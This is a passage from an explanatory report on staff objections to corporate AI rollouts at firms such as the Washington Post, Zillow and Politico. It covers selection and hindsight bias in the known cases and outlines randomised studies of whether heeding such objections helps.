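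### Rollouts with other endings

Politico's journalists, unlike those at the Post and G/O Media, had a contract that let them go to arbitration, and they got Politico to withdraw the tools they objected to. The ruling is the strongest evidence among these cases because the arbitrator heard both sides. But it addressed only whether Politico had kept its contract, not whether readers were better off without the tools.

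At the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, staff and their union got 45 job cuts reversed, although the voice bot stayed.

Cases in which staff objected and were wrong are harder to find. IgniteTech, the software company that replaced nearly 80% of its staff, is the best-known candidate, but the evidence that this went well comes from the chief executive who replaced them. The online education company whose sales staff had barely used an algorithm is a better example in one respect, because they kept using it after they were no longer required to. However, they may have been reluctant to use it without objecting to it.

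| Case and main evidence | Who knew | Who said so | Who heard | What changed | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, 2025 (leaked test results, press reports) | Testers, then the newsroom | Testers before the release, dozens of staff after it | Product review team, head of standards | A warning label | Errors reached listeners, and the podcasts continued |
| Zillow, 2021 (investors' allegations, press reports) | Pricing and renovation staff | Staff, on Slack and in meetings | Their managers | Nothing reported | Zillow closed the business and agreed to pay investors |
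| naviHealth, 2023 (press reports, families' allegations) | Case managers | Former employees, to reporters | Unclear inside the firm | Managers reportedly enforced the target | Lawsuit over denied care |
| G/O Media, 2023 (press reports) | A deputy editor | The same editor, in 18 points | Editor-in-chief | A promise to act on feedback | More AI-written articles |
| Commonwealth Bank, 2025 (union's account, bank's admission) | Call centre staff | Staff and their union | Management, with a tribunal case pending | Bank reversed 45 job cuts | Bot stayed, and the bank's use of AI grew |
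| Politico, 2024–2026 (arbitrator's finding) | Journalists | Their union | An arbitrator | Politico withdrew both tools | Withdrawal took 21 months |
| IgniteTech, 2023 (chief executive's account) | Disputed | Technical staff above all | Chief executive | Company replaced most of its staff | High profits, by the chief executive's account |

In most of these cases, someone with authority heard the objection, so employand staff silence alone does not explain the trouble. The two firms that gave up something they wanted, the Commonwealth Bank and Politico, both faced an outside body. Seven cases are too few to show that outside bodies made the difference, especially since how the cases became public affects which patterns appear.

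### Why the known cases are unrepresentative

The public learns of an objection mainly when something goes wrong and someone leaks a document, files a lawsuit or talks to a reporter, so the known cases can greatly overstate how often staff are right. As a hypothetical example, suppose staff object to 1,000 AI rollouts, of which 300 turn out badly and 700 turn out well. If reporters hear about 10% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones, they know of 30 objections that were right and 7 that were wrong. A reader would conclude that staff are right 81% of the time (30 ÷ 37), when the true figure is 30%.

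The cases that reach the public also leave out most of the occasions when dissent worked. If the Post's product team had read the test results and cancelled the podcast, Semafor would probably have had nothing to report. The NPR public editor's column *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal* (McBride, 2026) describes AI adoption inside the US broadcaster as "cautious and deliberate". That caution may have prevented several embarrassing launches, or it may have kept NPR from launching some good products, and neither would make the news. A reader of the known cases could therefore wrongly conclude that firms always ignore their staff.

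Firms publicise some cases themselves, and these are biased in the firms' favour. CommonSpirit's committee, which ended a contract for an AI scribe, appeared in a hospital association's article meant to show good governance. A chief executive who overruled objectors and regretted it is unlikely to give an interview about it.

Hindsight is a second source of distortion, because people who know how something ended tend to think they could have predicted it. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should have paid for someone to watch for floods. Of those who didn't know the outcome, 24% thought the precaution was necessary, while 57% of those who learned that a flood had occurred thought the city had been negligent not to take it. Apart from the outcome, both groups had the same information about the risk. Someone who reads the Post's test results after hearing about the invented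 quotations is in the second group's position.

It is also easy to find a warning after almost any failure, because large firms contain many people with doubts. Suppose 200 employees see a perfectly good AI system and each has a 2% chance of objecting to it anyway. The chance that at least one of them objects is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98.

If an AI system fails after rollout, a reporter can almost certainly find somebody who warned against it, even if the warning had nothing to do with the failure. An objection alone is therefore very weak evidence that the firm should have known better. The number of people who objected, what they knew and how specific their warnings were are much more informative.

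The cases differ in how much they rely on people's memories. The Post's testers recorded failure rates before the release, so memory could not have altered them. Whitbrook's 18 points came after publication, but anyone could check them against the article. Zillow's former employees described their concerns after the business had closed, and some may have remembered mild unease as a clear warning. The dated Slack messages that employees reportedly sent in 2021 could show what they actually predicted.

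Despite these limits, a single well-documented case can refute a general claim. The Post's podcast shows that a firm may release a flawed AI product even after somebody tests it and reports the result. Politico's case shows that employees can get an AI tool withdrawn. Cases can also reveal obstacles that nobody would think to look for in an experiment, such as a price increase that analysts can see in their spreadsheet but cannot change.

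Cases cannot show how often staff are right, or whether a firm would have done better to listen to them. Even Zillow might not have done better, because its home-buying business had not made a profit in its first few years and needed to become much larger to do so. If Zillow had followed its analysts' prices, it would have lost less on each house, but it might have bought too few houses to keep the business open.

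### The comparison that is missing

To measure how often staff are right, researchers would have to choose the rollouts before anyone knew how they would end. Such a study could work like this:

1. A group of firms registers every AI rollout at the business case stage, including small ones.
2. For each rollout, the researchers record every objection, its date, who made it and to whom, and what the objector expects to happen.
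3. They record what the firm did, using the six outcomes from the first section or something similar.
4. A year later, assessors who do not know about the objections judge each rollout by measures that the researchers fixed at the start. These include errors and costs to customers and staff as well as the firm's profit.

The researchers could then calculate what proportion of bad projects and what proportion of good projects staff flag, which together determine whether a veto is worthwhile. Not telling the assessors about the objections would remove much of the hindsight problem. Registering every rollout would include the quiet successes and mistaken objections that reporters never hear about.

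This would still not show whether acting on objections helps, because nobody learns how a cancelled project would have turned out. Firms might also take objections more seriously when a project is already in trouble, which would make the projects where they listened look worse than the rest. To get around this, firms could randomly assign half of the rollouts that staff flag to an independent two-week test before launch, with a stop rule, and let the other half proceed as planned. They could exclude any system that might seriously injure someone, since it would be wrong to launch it untested for the sake of an experiment.

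Suppose 40% of flagged rollouts turn out badly without the test and 28% with it. Such an experiment would need about 480 rollouts, split evenly between the two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Few firms flag that many AI projects, but an industry association or a regulator could combine results from several dozen firms.

A firm with many branches could run a smaller experiment on its own. It would launch the same AI system in every branch, but staff in a randomly chosen half could send a list of errors to the executive responsible and get a written reply to each item within two weeks. After six months, the firm would compare errors and customer complaints between the two halves. It would have to count errors in a random sample of cases, because branches with a reporting channel will report more errors even if no more occur. Until the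 experiment ended, executives would need to fix problems only in the branches that reported them, since a repair to the shared system would help both halves and hide the benefit of the reporting channel. The Chinese medical-device company produced a similar comparison by accident when its branches cut their AI quotas at different times.
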